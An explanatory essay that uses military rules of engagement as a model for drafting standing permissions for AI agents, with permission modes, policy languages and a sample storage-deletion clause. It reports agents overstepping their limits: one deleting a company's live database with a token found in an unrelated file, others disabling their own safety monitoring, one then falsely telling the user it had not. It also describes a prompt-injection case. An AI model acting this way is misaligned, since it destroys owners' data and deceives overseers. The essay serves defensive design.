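# Rules of Engagement as a Model for Standing Permissions Given to AI Agents

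## Rules of engagement and the permissions given to software agents

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority that set out when, where, against what and how the military may use force. Governments and senior commanders write them before an operation begins because pilots, ship's captains and patrol leaders often cannot ask before acting. Companies face a related problem with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to run commands or call services with little or no human input at each step. Some of these actions are destructive, meaning that they delete, overwrite, disable or expose something and are hard or impossible to undo. A company that does not want to approve every destructive action can give the agent a standing permission, which authorizes a class of actions in advance.

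### What rules of engagement are

Armed forces generally classify the rules of engagement (ROE) for real operations. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unclassified menu of model rules that officers of different countries can all read. Its numbered series cover many subjects, including warning shots, disabling fire, the search and detention of persons, land mines, the boarding of ships and interference with satellites. A drafter picks the rules that a mission needs and fills in the blanks with ranges, weapon types or nationalities. National authorities then approve the result or, for a multinational force, the governing body of an organisation such as the UN does. ROE have the status of guidance in some countries and are lawful commands in others.

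The law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules that govern fighting, sets the outer limit on what ROE can permit. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, for instance, and prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. ROE may be stricter than this law. A government may accept less civilian damage than the law would tolerate, or put certain targets or weapons off limits. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, a government may do this to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. But a government cannot use ROE to make an unlawful attack lawful.

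ROE also differ from mission orders, which assign the task. An operation order might send a frigate to a strait to inspect cargo ships, while the ROE determine whether its crew may fire a warning shot at a ship that refuses to stop. The frigate's approach and distance are matters of tactics, which Cole and colleagues leave to the commander's judgement. Keeping limits and tasks in separate documents lets a minister who wants to avoid a quarrel with a neighbouring country set limits without rewriting the admiral's plan to search the strait.

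US rules of engagement have two layers. The base layer is the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction dated 13 June 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form after a freedom of information request. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. They apply to all US military operations outside US territory and to the air and sea defence of the country itself. They remain in effect until rescinded, so a ship that sails without special instructions already has rules to follow.

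On top of these come supplemental measures, which tailor the rules to a particular mission. Measures numbered 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval. Those numbered 100 to 599 allow commanders to place limits on the use of force. The two sets generally work in opposite directions, as the chapter *Rules of Engagement* makes clear: a measure that the Secretary holds back usually opens up something that was off limits, while the measures in the hands of subordinate commanders only restrict. (The US system starts from a permissive default, under which what is not forbidden is allowed; Cole and colleagues start from a restrictive one.)

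Both layers depend on the distinction between using force in self-defence and using it to accomplish a mission. Self-defence answers an attack or the threat of an imminent one, which the rules call a hostile act and hostile intent. Force for mission accomplishment serves the assigned task, such as destroying a bridge or stopping a smuggler's boat. Superiors can grant, narrow or withhold authority to use force for a mission on political, military or legal grounds, but they have much less say over self-defence. In the text the Department of Defense released, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, although they may limit how individual members defend themselves. A unit abroad on a training exercise may therefore have no authority to use force for its mission but still be free to shoot back. The boundary is not always clear in practice, and it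 varies by country. Cole and colleagues note that some governments allow superiors to limit even a unit's self-defence.

### How a software agent acts

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or use a service with particular arguments. The program carries out or rejects each request and returns the result to the model. The model then writes its next request, and this cycle repeats many times in a long task.

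Google's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Gemini CLI, describes how the program decides whether to allow a tool call. The program compares the tool's name and arguments with a set of rules and applies the matching rule with the highest priority. That rule can have one of three results: allow the call, deny it, or ask the user. An administrator's rules outrank a user's. If no user is present, the program treats "ask" as "deny". If a rule bans a tool outright, the program does not show the tool to the model. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that Google would stop serving Gemini CLI to consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, while business customers could keep using it.

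What an agent can reach also depends on its credential and its sandbox. A credential is a digital token or key that a system accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things. A cloud provider will normally carry out a deletion request that comes with a valid credential, whoever or whatever wrote the request. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a container enforces around the agent's commands, for example by letting them write to only one folder and blocking network access. A sandbox on a laptop protects the laptop, but if the agent can connect to a cloud service and has a powerful credential for it, the safety of the files there depends mostly on what the credential permits.

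ROE work only through people who know and obey them, since a rifle fires whether or not the rules allow the shot. Software has an advantage over armies because a company can enforce some limits regardless of what the agent chooses. Anthropic states that the permission rules in its coding agent, Claude Code, are enforced by the program rather than the model. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows.

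### Permission modes in late 2026

Permissions are most developed in coding agents, because their makers have had to decide how often a program that can run any command should stop and ask. These agents let the user choose a permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the choices in Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes those in Codex. The modes have different names but fall into roughly the same four groups.

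| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves most actions | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox, with approval on request |
| The agent keeps within limits set beforehand and never asks | "dontAsk" mode, with a list of approved tools | Approvals off, with the sandbox as the limit |
| A second model reviews actions | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Everything runs | "bypassPermissions" mode | Full access without approvals |

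In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files without asking but asks for approval before most edits, shell commands and network connections. Codex formerly had an "untrusted" policy that prompted the user before every command that changed anything, even where the sandbox already restricted the command. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired this policy on 20 August 2026. Codex's read-only setting comes close to it. OpenAI says that Codex can inspect files in this setting but needs approval to edit them or run commands.

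A list of allowed commands suits unattended work. In "dontAsk" mode, Claude Code runs tools the user has already approved, along with harmless reads, and refuses any other call without asking. An automated job might be allowed only to read files and run one test suite. Codex can work similarly with approvals off, doing whatever its sandbox allows.

In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, which uses automatic review. A separate model, the classifier, examines actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or touch infrastructure it does not recognise. Codex's reviewer examines only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays unchanged. The reviewer denies requests that it rates as critical risks, and allows high-risk ones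 only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends automatic review as the safest useful setup for most people.

All three companies also offer a mode with almost no checks, which Cursor describes as suitable for users who accept the risk and want no prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends the company's version only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Even in this version, rules that explicitly deny a tool still apply, and by default Claude Code asks before deleting a user's home directory.

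Modes set a baseline, and users add rules to approve or block particular tools, much as US commanders add supplemental measures to the standing rules. Auto mode's treatment of destructive actions is even closer to a military grant of authority. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion on cloud storage and the removal of a database or similar resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. A user can lift most of these blocks by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval then covers a single action, unless the user "granted the approval as standing". Anthropic advises writing a lasting rule for routine patterns. The company also says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

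### An agent that deletes storage

A company keeps its files with a cloud provider and pays monthly for a large amount of storage that nobody uses any more. The company gives an agent a credential for the storage account and has it run every night, when no employee is there to answer questions. The agent's entire standing permission is "Delete storage that is no longer in use."

In military terms, the instruction to delete unused files gives the agent authority for a mission. The agent is not acting in self-defense, so it may delete only what someone in the company has authorized. The instruction is also closer to a mission order than to a rule of engagement, because it assigns the task without specifying what counts as unused, which files are out of bounds, who may change the permission or when it ends.

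### Why authority comes in advance

Armies and companies both grant authority in advance because some decisions must be made quickly, contact can be lost, and there are too many decisions to approve one by one. The importance of each reason differs between armies and companies.

Speed matters more to armies than to most software agents. The text of the US standing rules released by the Department of Defense includes guidance on defending American citizens and property at sea in an emergency when there is "insufficient time to communicate with higher authority". A crew that waits for an answer while a missile approaches may lose the ship. An agent that waits usually loses only some working time. If the storage agent put off a deletion until an engineer arrived in the morning, the company would pay for a few more hours of storage. Some agents do face emergencies, such as one that has to disconnect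 a server while an intruder is copying data from it. But for routine cleanup, speed is a poor reason to allow an irreversible action.

The comparison is closer for lost contact. ROE convey national policy to commanders in the field, and the chapter *Rules of Engagement* singles out the circumstances in which commanders may be unable to reach higher authority. An agent scheduled to run at night is also out of contact, but the company has chosen that arrangement and could pay someone to be on call. The products default to caution when nobody answers. If Claude Code runs with no user at the keyboard and no mode chosen, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any call that would have needed approval. Work that depends on those calls can only get done if permission is granted before the run starts.

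The best reason to give software agents standing permissions is probably the number of decisions people would otherwise have to make. A defence secretary cannot rule on every warning shot, and a programmer with several agents at work is in a similar position. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. Users approve 97% of the prompts, a sign of what engineers call approval fatigue, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to justify its switch to automatic review, and a high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless. The share of bypassed sessions is harder to dismiss. Given a choice between constant prompts and none, many users choose none, and a well-drafted standing permission would give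 them more control than they have now.

### From military AI to civilian software

Tobias Vestner, who directs research and policy advice at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposed governing military AI through ROE in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He writes that policymakers want regulation of military AI to be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible, and argues that ROE can meet these requirements. ROE are holistic because they already combine political, military and legal considerations, and they could include ethical ones, such as how much error is acceptable in a given system. They are specific because a force can issue different rules for different uses; an autonomous weapon needs different limits from a program that helps manage health care. They are concrete because a force can write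 them for a single mission, and flexible because they usually state who, at which level of command, may change them.

Vestner also suggests that such rules could confine an AI system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, or require direct, shared or supervisory human control. They could set time checks and list targets that the system must not engage. They could also define which unexpected events the system should flag to its operator and which the operator should report to a superior. A new legal review might follow if an algorithm developed new features.

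Vestner argues that the form fits, but offers no example of a force that has written such rules and no evidence about whether operators would follow them under pressure. Others look for control earlier, during development. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the international commission GC REAIM, an initiative of the Dutch foreign ministry, calls for developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage. The approaches are compatible, since a well-designed system still needs instructions for each mission.

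Using ROE as a model for civilian software is different from Vestner's proposal. Vestner's rules would mostly bind human commanders and operators, who are under military discipline and the law of war, whereas a company's standing permission binds the agent or the program around it. The company usually risks its own property or its customers', and there is no enemy whose losses count as success. A military practice may therefore work for a reason that doesn't apply in a data centre. A feature of ROE carries over if the reason it works for soldiers also holds for software.

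Software agents don't need an equivalent of the small cards with simplified rules that soldiers often carry. The cards help soldiers because a person under fire cannot consult or remember a long document. A program can check every tool call against the full list of rules, so a shortened version would only lose detail. Agents can still lose instructions, however. If a user tells Claude Code in conversation not to do something, the restriction can disappear when the program condenses the conversation to save space. Anthropic's remedy is to write the restriction as a deny rule, which the program applies every time.

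The military practice of setting limits separately from tasks also suits software agents. It works for armies because the people who set a task and the people who answer for its consequences want different things, which is also true in companies. An engineer who wants a smaller storage bill will phrase the task broadly, but the colleague responsible for the company's records can put limits in settings that the engineer's prompt does not change.

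## How an authority states what may be attacked or destroyed

Rules written in advance cannot cover every situation, so the authority must also decide whether troops may take actions the rules do not mention. A permissive default allows whatever the rules do not forbid, while a restrictive one allows only what they grant. For example, if the rules never mention smoke grenades, troops may use them under a permissive default but not under a restrictive one.

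### Permissive and restrictive defaults

The US standing rules for operations abroad are permissive. In the text that the Department of Defense released, commanders may use "any lawful weapon or tactic available for mission accomplishment", unless a supplemental measure restricts it or it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander, a senior officer directly below the Secretary. If somebody asks for clarity, commanders can also issue a supplemental measure to confirm that an action is allowed.

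The same document contains a second set of rules for troops who support civil authorities or carry out routine duties inside the United States. These rules are restrictive, meaning that troops need the Secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic not approved in them. Force is normally a last resort, and troops must use the minimum necessary. The rules list what justifies deadly force, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, the theft of missiles or explosives, and the sabotage of infrastructure that the President has designated as vital to public health or safety. Troops may not fire warning shots on US territory except to protect naval vessels.

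Which of the two defaults a country's forces follow seems to depend more on the type of job than on geography. Pilots who defend US airspace follow the permissive rules unless the Secretary directs otherwise, while guards at a US base abroad follow the restrictive ones. An enemy adapts, so a commander who needed permission for every tactic the drafters had not foreseen would react too slowly. Troops who support the police work among people they are supposed to protect. They have few legitimate reasons to shoot, so a drafter can list those reasons, and shooting the wrong person is usually worse than holding fire.

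Cole and colleagues apply their restrictive default to everything beyond self-defence, with a few exceptions. Ships and aircraft keep their ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight unless a rule limits them. Troops may fire at targets that they or an observer can see, but they need a rule permitting them to fire artillery when nobody is watching where the shells land. One set of rules can therefore allow ordinary or well-controlled actions by default while requiring explicit permission for those that are harder to control.

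A software agent that can delete things is like troops operating in their own country, because it works among what it is supposed to protect and can usually wait before acting. A restrictive default therefore makes sense for destructive actions. A permissive default is reasonable for harmless steps, such as checking the size of a file, and for work in a sandbox that contains nothing of value.

### Numbered rules with blanks

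Series 42 of Cole and colleagues' rules covers the inspection, seizure and destruction of property. Rule 42N prohibits the destruction of whatever property the drafter names. Rule 42O reads "Destruction of (SPECIFY property) in (SPECIFY circumstances) is permitted", and the drafter must fill each blank marked SPECIFY. A naval force might enter "boats carrying explosives" in the first blank and "after the crew has left" in the second.

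Other rules have blanks for places and methods. Rule 30A allows attacks on military objectives within a specified area. These include declared hostile forces, which troops may engage because of what they are, without waiting for them to threaten or attack. A note attached to the rule names those forces. A drafter can combine Rule 30A with rules from Series 31, which govern how a crew must identify a target before firing. One of these requires visual identification together with other methods, which the drafter picks from a list that includes thermal imaging, electronic intercepts and the target's flight path.

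Explicit prohibitions are useful even under a restrictive default because they can make exceptions to a broad permission. If rule 30A permits attacks in an area, rule 30C can exclude a dam inside it. Prohibitions also prevent misunderstandings about important subjects. Cole and colleagues require every set of ROE to include a rule on each of individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the drafter chooses to ban the activity.

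Before seeking approval, the drafters compare the finished rules with the tasks in the operation order. If a frigate has orders to inspect cargo ships but no rule allows its crew to board them, the drafters can fix the gap before the ship sails. They can also mark a rule as retained, which means nobody may use it until a named commander approves.

### Protected lists

A permission usually covers a category, which may include things that the permission's author would never have agreed to destroy. A permission to attack bridges used by enemy convoys might cover a bridge that also carries a city's only water main. Armed forces deal with this by keeping lists of what to protect. A no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, embassies and religious sites. A restricted target list names legitimate targets subject to special limits, such as a power station whose generators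 the population will need after the war.

Cole and colleagues place these lists in targeting directives, separate from the ROE. In their model checklist for an attack, the planner confirms that the ROE or orders authorise the attack, then separately checks whether the target is on the lists. If it is, the planner must not attack, even though the ROE would otherwise allow it.

An officer may want to destroy a building because it matters to the enemy, without knowing that a clinic moved into it last week. Because the list of protected sites is separate from the ROE, someone who does know can add the building without reopening the ROE, and a later change to the ROE does not remove the protection. Checking the list can also catch some mistakes in the permission and limit the damage they do. But the list protects only what somebody remembered to include, so the permission itself still needs to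 be narrow.

A company can get the same protection from deny rules that override every permission. Many cloud providers also let customers lock individual resources against deletion. These measures work only if the agent cannot change them, because an agent that treats a lock as an obstacle may remove it if its credential allows it to. In the storage example, the colleague responsible for the company's records should maintain the protected list, and the agent should be able to read it but not edit it.

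### Limits on tool calls

A list of approved tools is too coarse for destructive work, because it can allow the deletion tool but can't limit what the agent deletes with it. Policy languages are more precise, because their rules can also depend on a tool call's arguments, such as the name of the file to delete. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as requiring a number to be below a limit or a recipient to be on a list. The program checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule matches. The result is much like a set of Sanremo rules, which also have a restrictive default and blanks for the details.

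The system's main purpose is to defend against prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on the chat service Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy allows Slack messages only to the user's own account and has no rule that allows the agent to send email, so the program lets the agent post the summary but blocks the forwarding. Because the program checks only the call, it does this whether or not the injected text fooled the agent.

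A language model writes the policy for each task from the user's request. An organisation can add generic policies, which people write by hand and keep the same for every task. The program applies the generic policies first, and a task policy cannot allow a call that a generic policy forbids. A generic policy can therefore serve as a no-strike list.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in simulated tasks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, chat and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before. On AgentDojo, they also tried a simpler defence that removed whole tools the task did not seem to need. It blocked more legitimate work and stopped fewer attacks, because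 it could not separate good and bad uses of the same tool. This comparison is good evidence for controlling the arguments passed to tools as well as the tools themselves.

These tests used GPT-4o, which is an old model by late 2026. Newer models are harder to fool, but the system's rules still cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

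The experiments measured attacks by outsiders on users whose requests were harmless, but not how often an agent with a vague instruction deletes the wrong thing, which is the bigger worry for the storage agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that is too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviews the system and points out that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

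### A token that allowed too much

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts of what happened.

Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in his company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk). It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. The volume held live customer data, and Crane says it was gone in nine seconds.

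Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that it gave access to everything in the account. He says that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the company did not make the right choice obvious. Crane disputes that customers could limit tokens by environment and complains that they could not limit them by type of action either. Without limits on actions, a token for managing a live website's domains might still be able to delete that website's data, even if the token were limited to one environment.

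The agent also had written instructions. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it cited a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user requested them. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the wording of the rule shows a problem with permissive defaults. The rule covered only git commands, so it did not ban the more dangerous act of deleting a disk through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests.

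The volume's backups disappeared from view with it, so Crane first restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the lost data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company has since added the same delay to the API.

### Permission inferred from a task

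An agent can also exceed its authority by reading too much into its instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which agents weakened internal safety monitoring. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user it had not done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a form of "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

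Both agents had considered the safeguards, so a general reminder that monitoring is important might not have stopped them. A clearer rule about what counts as permission might have helped. Armed forces have such a rule because they separate tasks from authority. An order to inspect cargo ships, for example, does not authorise a captain to sink one. A company can likewise decide that a task description never authorises a destructive action, and that only a rule naming the action does. A program should enforce that decision wherever possible, because an agent that misreads its task may also misread the rule.

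### The storage agent's scope clause

Using rule 42O as a pattern, the company could replace the storage agent's current permission, "Delete storage that is no longer in use", with this clause:

> The agent may delete storage volumes in the test account that are labeled "temporary", are not attached to a server and have had no reads or writes for 120 days. It may use only the provider's recoverable delete command, on one volume at a time and no more than 20 a night. It may not delete backups or anything on the protected list. It may list and inspect storage in the test account but may not change it in any other way.

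Each entry guards against a different mistake.

| Blank | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The test account | Deleting customers' data during a cleanup of test data |
| Target | Volumes labelled "temporary" | Deleting old tax records because nobody opens them |
| Circumstances | No server attached, and no reads or writes for 120 days | Deleting a disk that a server still needs, or one that staff use only once a quarter |
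| Means | The recoverable delete command | Losing a volume permanently before anyone notices the error |
| Quantity | One at a time, at most 20 a night | Emptying the account because of a faulty search |
| Exceptions | Backups and the protected list | Losing the copies needed for recovery, or a valuable volume with the wrong label |

A limit of 90 days would be slightly too short for a program that runs once a quarter, since a quarter can last 92 days. The nightly limit should be low enough that the company could restore everything the agent might delete between checks of its work.

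A rule about arguments is not enough to enforce the clause. The request that deleted the PocketOS database identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not show whether the volume held test data or customer records. The company could give the agent a deletion tool that looks up the volume's account, label and last use, and checks the protected list, before passing on a request. The tool could also count the night's deletions, whereas each rule in Shi and colleagues' language examines one call at a time.

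The tool should hold the credential that permits deletion, so that the agent cannot bypass these checks by contacting the provider directly. That credential should work only in the test account and only for the actions in the clause. The agent needs only a credential for listing and inspecting volumes. The company should also keep other tokens out of files that the agent can read, since the PocketOS agent found its token in such a file.

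### What precision costs

A precise rule also excludes cases that its author would have approved. If an engineer labels a volume "temp" instead of "temporary", the storage agent will leave it alone and the company will keep paying for it. That wastes little money, but other exclusions could do more harm. Suppose a faulty program fills the test account with useless data one night and stops an important test. The agent could solve the problem by deleting the new volumes, but the clause forbids this because they are only an hour old, and the company loses a night's work.

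Shi and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. When they fixed the policy at the start of each AgentDojo task, the share of successful attacks fell to 2.5%, but agents completed fewer tasks than when the policy could expand during the task. Some tasks cannot be planned fully in advance. In the example of the emailed to-do list, nothing shows that the agent will need Slack until it reads the email.

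Their system therefore allows the policy to change during a task but treats narrowing and expansion differently. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows only calls that P already allowed. Any other change is an expansion. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, compares the two policies. The system applies a narrowing automatically and sends an expansion for approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human reviewer would have had few to consider. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

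The solver can detect that an update widens a policy, but not whether the change is justified. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that malicious text in a tool's results could cause an update that loosens the rules. The approval step prevents this only if the reviewer recognises the bad request, so it gives little protection to a user who accepts every expansion without reading it.

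Cole and colleagues leave spare numbers and letters throughout their menu of rules so that drafters can add rules for unforeseen cases in the standard format. They also recommend that political leaders explain their aims in plain language, to help commanders respond as a situation develops. The US standing rules are likewise meant to give commanders enough of the underlying policy to handle surprises, and they state that ROE "can never substitute for their sound judgment".

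A company can safely copy the spare numbers, but it should be more careful about asking an agent to act on the purpose behind a rule. Knowing the purpose might help the storage agent decide not to delete something, such as a volume labelled "temporary" that contains customer invoices. But the agent should not treat the purpose as authority to delete something outside the clause. The OpenAI agents made much the same mistake when they took instructions about something else as permission.

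The company also has to decide what the agent does after a refusal. By default, Shi and colleagues' system returns a message that includes the words "Please try other tools or arguments", but it can instead stop the agent or notify the user. The default message is useful to an agent that still has a summary to post, but dangerous for one that is trying to delete something. When the PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, it found another token. If the deletion tool refuses a request, the storage agent should leave that volume alone, record the refusal and move on to the next volume. An engineer can read the record in the morning and correct the label or propose a new rule.

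## Who may grant authority and who may pass it on

An engineer who reads the storage agent's record of refusals may want a wider rule but may not be the right person to approve it. Armed forces decide in advance which commanders may approve which kinds of rules and how much of that authority they may delegate.

### Three levels of approval

The US standing rules number their supplemental measures by who may approve them. The text the Department of Defense released has three approval levels.

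| Measures | Who may approve them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The Secretary of Defense | 009: protect and evacuate citizens of other countries during an evacuation of Americans |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds the power | 110: use riot control agents such as pepper spray |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | 257: keep ships a set distance from a coast |

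Decisions reserved for senior officials tend to affect people far from the scene. Only the President or the Secretary may authorise US troops to defend foreign forces or civilians, for instance, and within the department only the Secretary may approve operations to intercept ships at sea. A captain can see the ship ahead but may not know that its government is in delicate talks with Washington. An order to stay 50 nautical miles from a coast is less likely to have such distant effects, so a more junior commander can give it.

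The Secretary can also pass on the power to approve the use of something, which is separate from permission to use it. Measure 023 lets combatant commanders approve material for psychological operations, within whatever restrictions the Secretary specifies.

A company could sort its agents' permissions the same way. The head of infrastructure might approve deletions in accounts that hold customers' data, a team leader might approve deletions in a test account, and any engineer could revoke a permission.

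### Retained rules

Some rules may be used only after a named commander approves. Cole and colleagues give examples in their fictional Operation Restore Stability, in which a multinational naval force enforces UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Captains may fire warning shots without approval, but they need approval from the commander of the operation to use disabling fire, which stops a ship by damaging it. To board a ship whose crew does not cooperate, they need approval from that officer's superior, the commander of the multinational force.

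The approval can cover a single case, or a whole period, area or mission. Case-by-case approval gives the senior commander the most control but requires a new request each time. Approval for a whole mission makes the retained rule work much like an ordinary one. Either way, the decision can be quick because the drafters have already settled the wording. Captains generally ask by the fastest means available, and both sides confirm the approval formally afterwards.

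A retained rule names the person who must approve an action. The approval prompt in a coding agent is a simple kind of retained rule, but it goes to whoever is at the keyboard, who may know less about the risks than a named approver.

A retained rule could also help with the faulty program that fills the test account with useless data. The company could write a rule that allows the agent to delete such volumes before 120 days have passed, and retain it for the head of infrastructure. An engineer planning a risky test could ask that afternoon for approval covering one program's volumes for one night. The agent would not need to wake anyone, and its permission would return to normal the next day.

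### Narrowing without widening

Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not authorise their forces to exceed them. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* gives the example of a task force commander whose superior has placed no limit on artillery fire at targets that nobody is observing. The commander can add a restriction on such fire and send the combined rules to the units below. If the superior had banned such fire, the commander could not allow it.

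In the notation for software policies, if P₀ is the original set of rules and P₁ and P₂ are the versions that successive commanders pass on, then A(P₂) ⊆ A(P₁) ⊆ A(P₀). However many commanders pass on the rules, no subordinate has authority that the original rules did not grant. The Secretary can rely on this without reading every colonel's orders.

When US commanders at any level restrict rules that the Secretary has approved, they must also tell the Secretary as soon as practicable, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A restriction meant as a precaution can still do harm, because a patrol may need the artillery that its commander has ruled out. If several commanders each add a small restriction, the patrol may end up with much less authority than the Secretary intended. Without these reports, the Secretary may plan operations around powers that the troops no longer have.

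Something like this may have happened in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 directive on the use of force frustrated many soldiers, although civilian deaths attributed to NATO forces fell. The Associated Press (2010) reported that General David Petraeus's replacement directive implied that some lower-level commanders had misread McChrystal's guidance and made their own rules stricter than necessary. Petraeus went further than a duty to report and barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without approval, according to the unclassified passages published in ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010). The directive's wording is only indirect evidence of over-restriction, and it does not show how many units were affected or what harm resulted.

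Too much authority can lead to chaotic and uncoordinated operations, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) warns that subordinates without enough authority to act may also go beyond their limits. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it used a token from an unrelated file. Companies should therefore record who narrows an agent's permission and tell the person who approved that permission. If the storage agent refuses the same harmless deletion every night, somebody may have narrowed its permission too far.

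### Request, authorisation and implementation

A commander who needs more authority has to ask for it. Cole and colleagues divide the process into three steps, each with its own type of message:

1. In a request, a commander asks a superior to add, change or cancel a rule. Any commander in the chain may do this. The request must explain why the force needs the rule and what will happen if the superior refuses.
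2. In an authorisation, the appropriate headquarters grants or denies the rule.
3. In an implementation message, the commander who received the authority passes it to the units below, possibly with extra guidance or restrictions. The commander may also withhold a rule that headquarters has authorised.

In Operation Restore Stability, warships from a country called Bravo are harassing the force, and Bravo is letting smugglers use its territorial sea. The commander of the operation requests two rules. Rule 20D would permit force, including deadly force, against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission. Rule 50F would let ships enter Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt the smuggling. The commander of the multinational force grants 20D but refuses 50F for now, because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. The commander of the operation then passes 20D to the task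 force and explains that 50F is not available.

The refusal shows why the officer at sea, who knows about the smugglers, sends the request to a superior, who knows about the diplomacy. Because the superior gives a reason, the officer also knows when it might be worth asking again.

A company could learn from flaws in the sample messages. Cole and colleagues require a request to state what will happen if the superior refuses, but the sample request doesn't. The opening paragraph of the authorisation mistakenly grants 20C instead of 20D. A person would notice the error because the message also includes the full text of the new rule, but a program that read only the opening paragraph would not. Rule 20C was already in effect and allowed deadly force to accomplish the mission, so the force may not have needed 20D. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* says that lawyers at a higher headquarters sometimes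 find that the existing rules already give a unit the authority it wants.

The same chapter advises US commanders to explain what has changed since their superiors wrote the rules, such as an unforeseen new mission. Requests for measures at the Secretary's level should be rare. A request goes up the chain of command, and any headquarters on the way may reject it.

An agent could draft such a request, but a person should decide on it. A reviewer who sees only a command has little basis for a decision. If the storage agent also had to state what would happen if the request were refused, the reviewer might see that leaving a volume alone until Monday would cost the company two dollars. The reviewer should check the stated reason against the company's records, since a prompt injection could lead an agent to make a false but convincing case.

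### An agent with its user's full rights

Many software agents start with far more authority than a commander would hand down, because they use the credentials of the person who runs them. Press reports in early 2026 about a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, drew attention to this practice. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages involving AI* summarises the Financial Times story that made the outage public. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted a system that customers used for 13 hours. The newspaper counted at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

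Amazon disputes much of this account. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

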